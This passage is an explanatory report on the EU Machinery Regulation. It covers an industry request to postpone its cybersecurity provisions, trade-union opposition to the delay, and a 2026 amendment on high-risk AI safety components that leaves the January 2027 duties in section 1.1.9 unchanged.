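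Four industry associations have asked to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The associations put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million for each machine platform. In the January 2026 version of the request, published by one of the four, the machine tool association CECIMO, they argue that two separate rounds of compliance work would be unmanageable. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay, pointing out that the hazards of remote access to machines were already well known.

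The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026, but the amendment concerns AI and does not grant the delay. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French occupational safety organisation, says the aim was to keep manufacturers from having to assess the same AI safety component under two laws. The amending regulation, 2026/1744 (also on EUR-Lex), requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It leaves section 1.1.9 unchanged, so the duties to protect safety settings and record interventions still begin on 20 January 2027.
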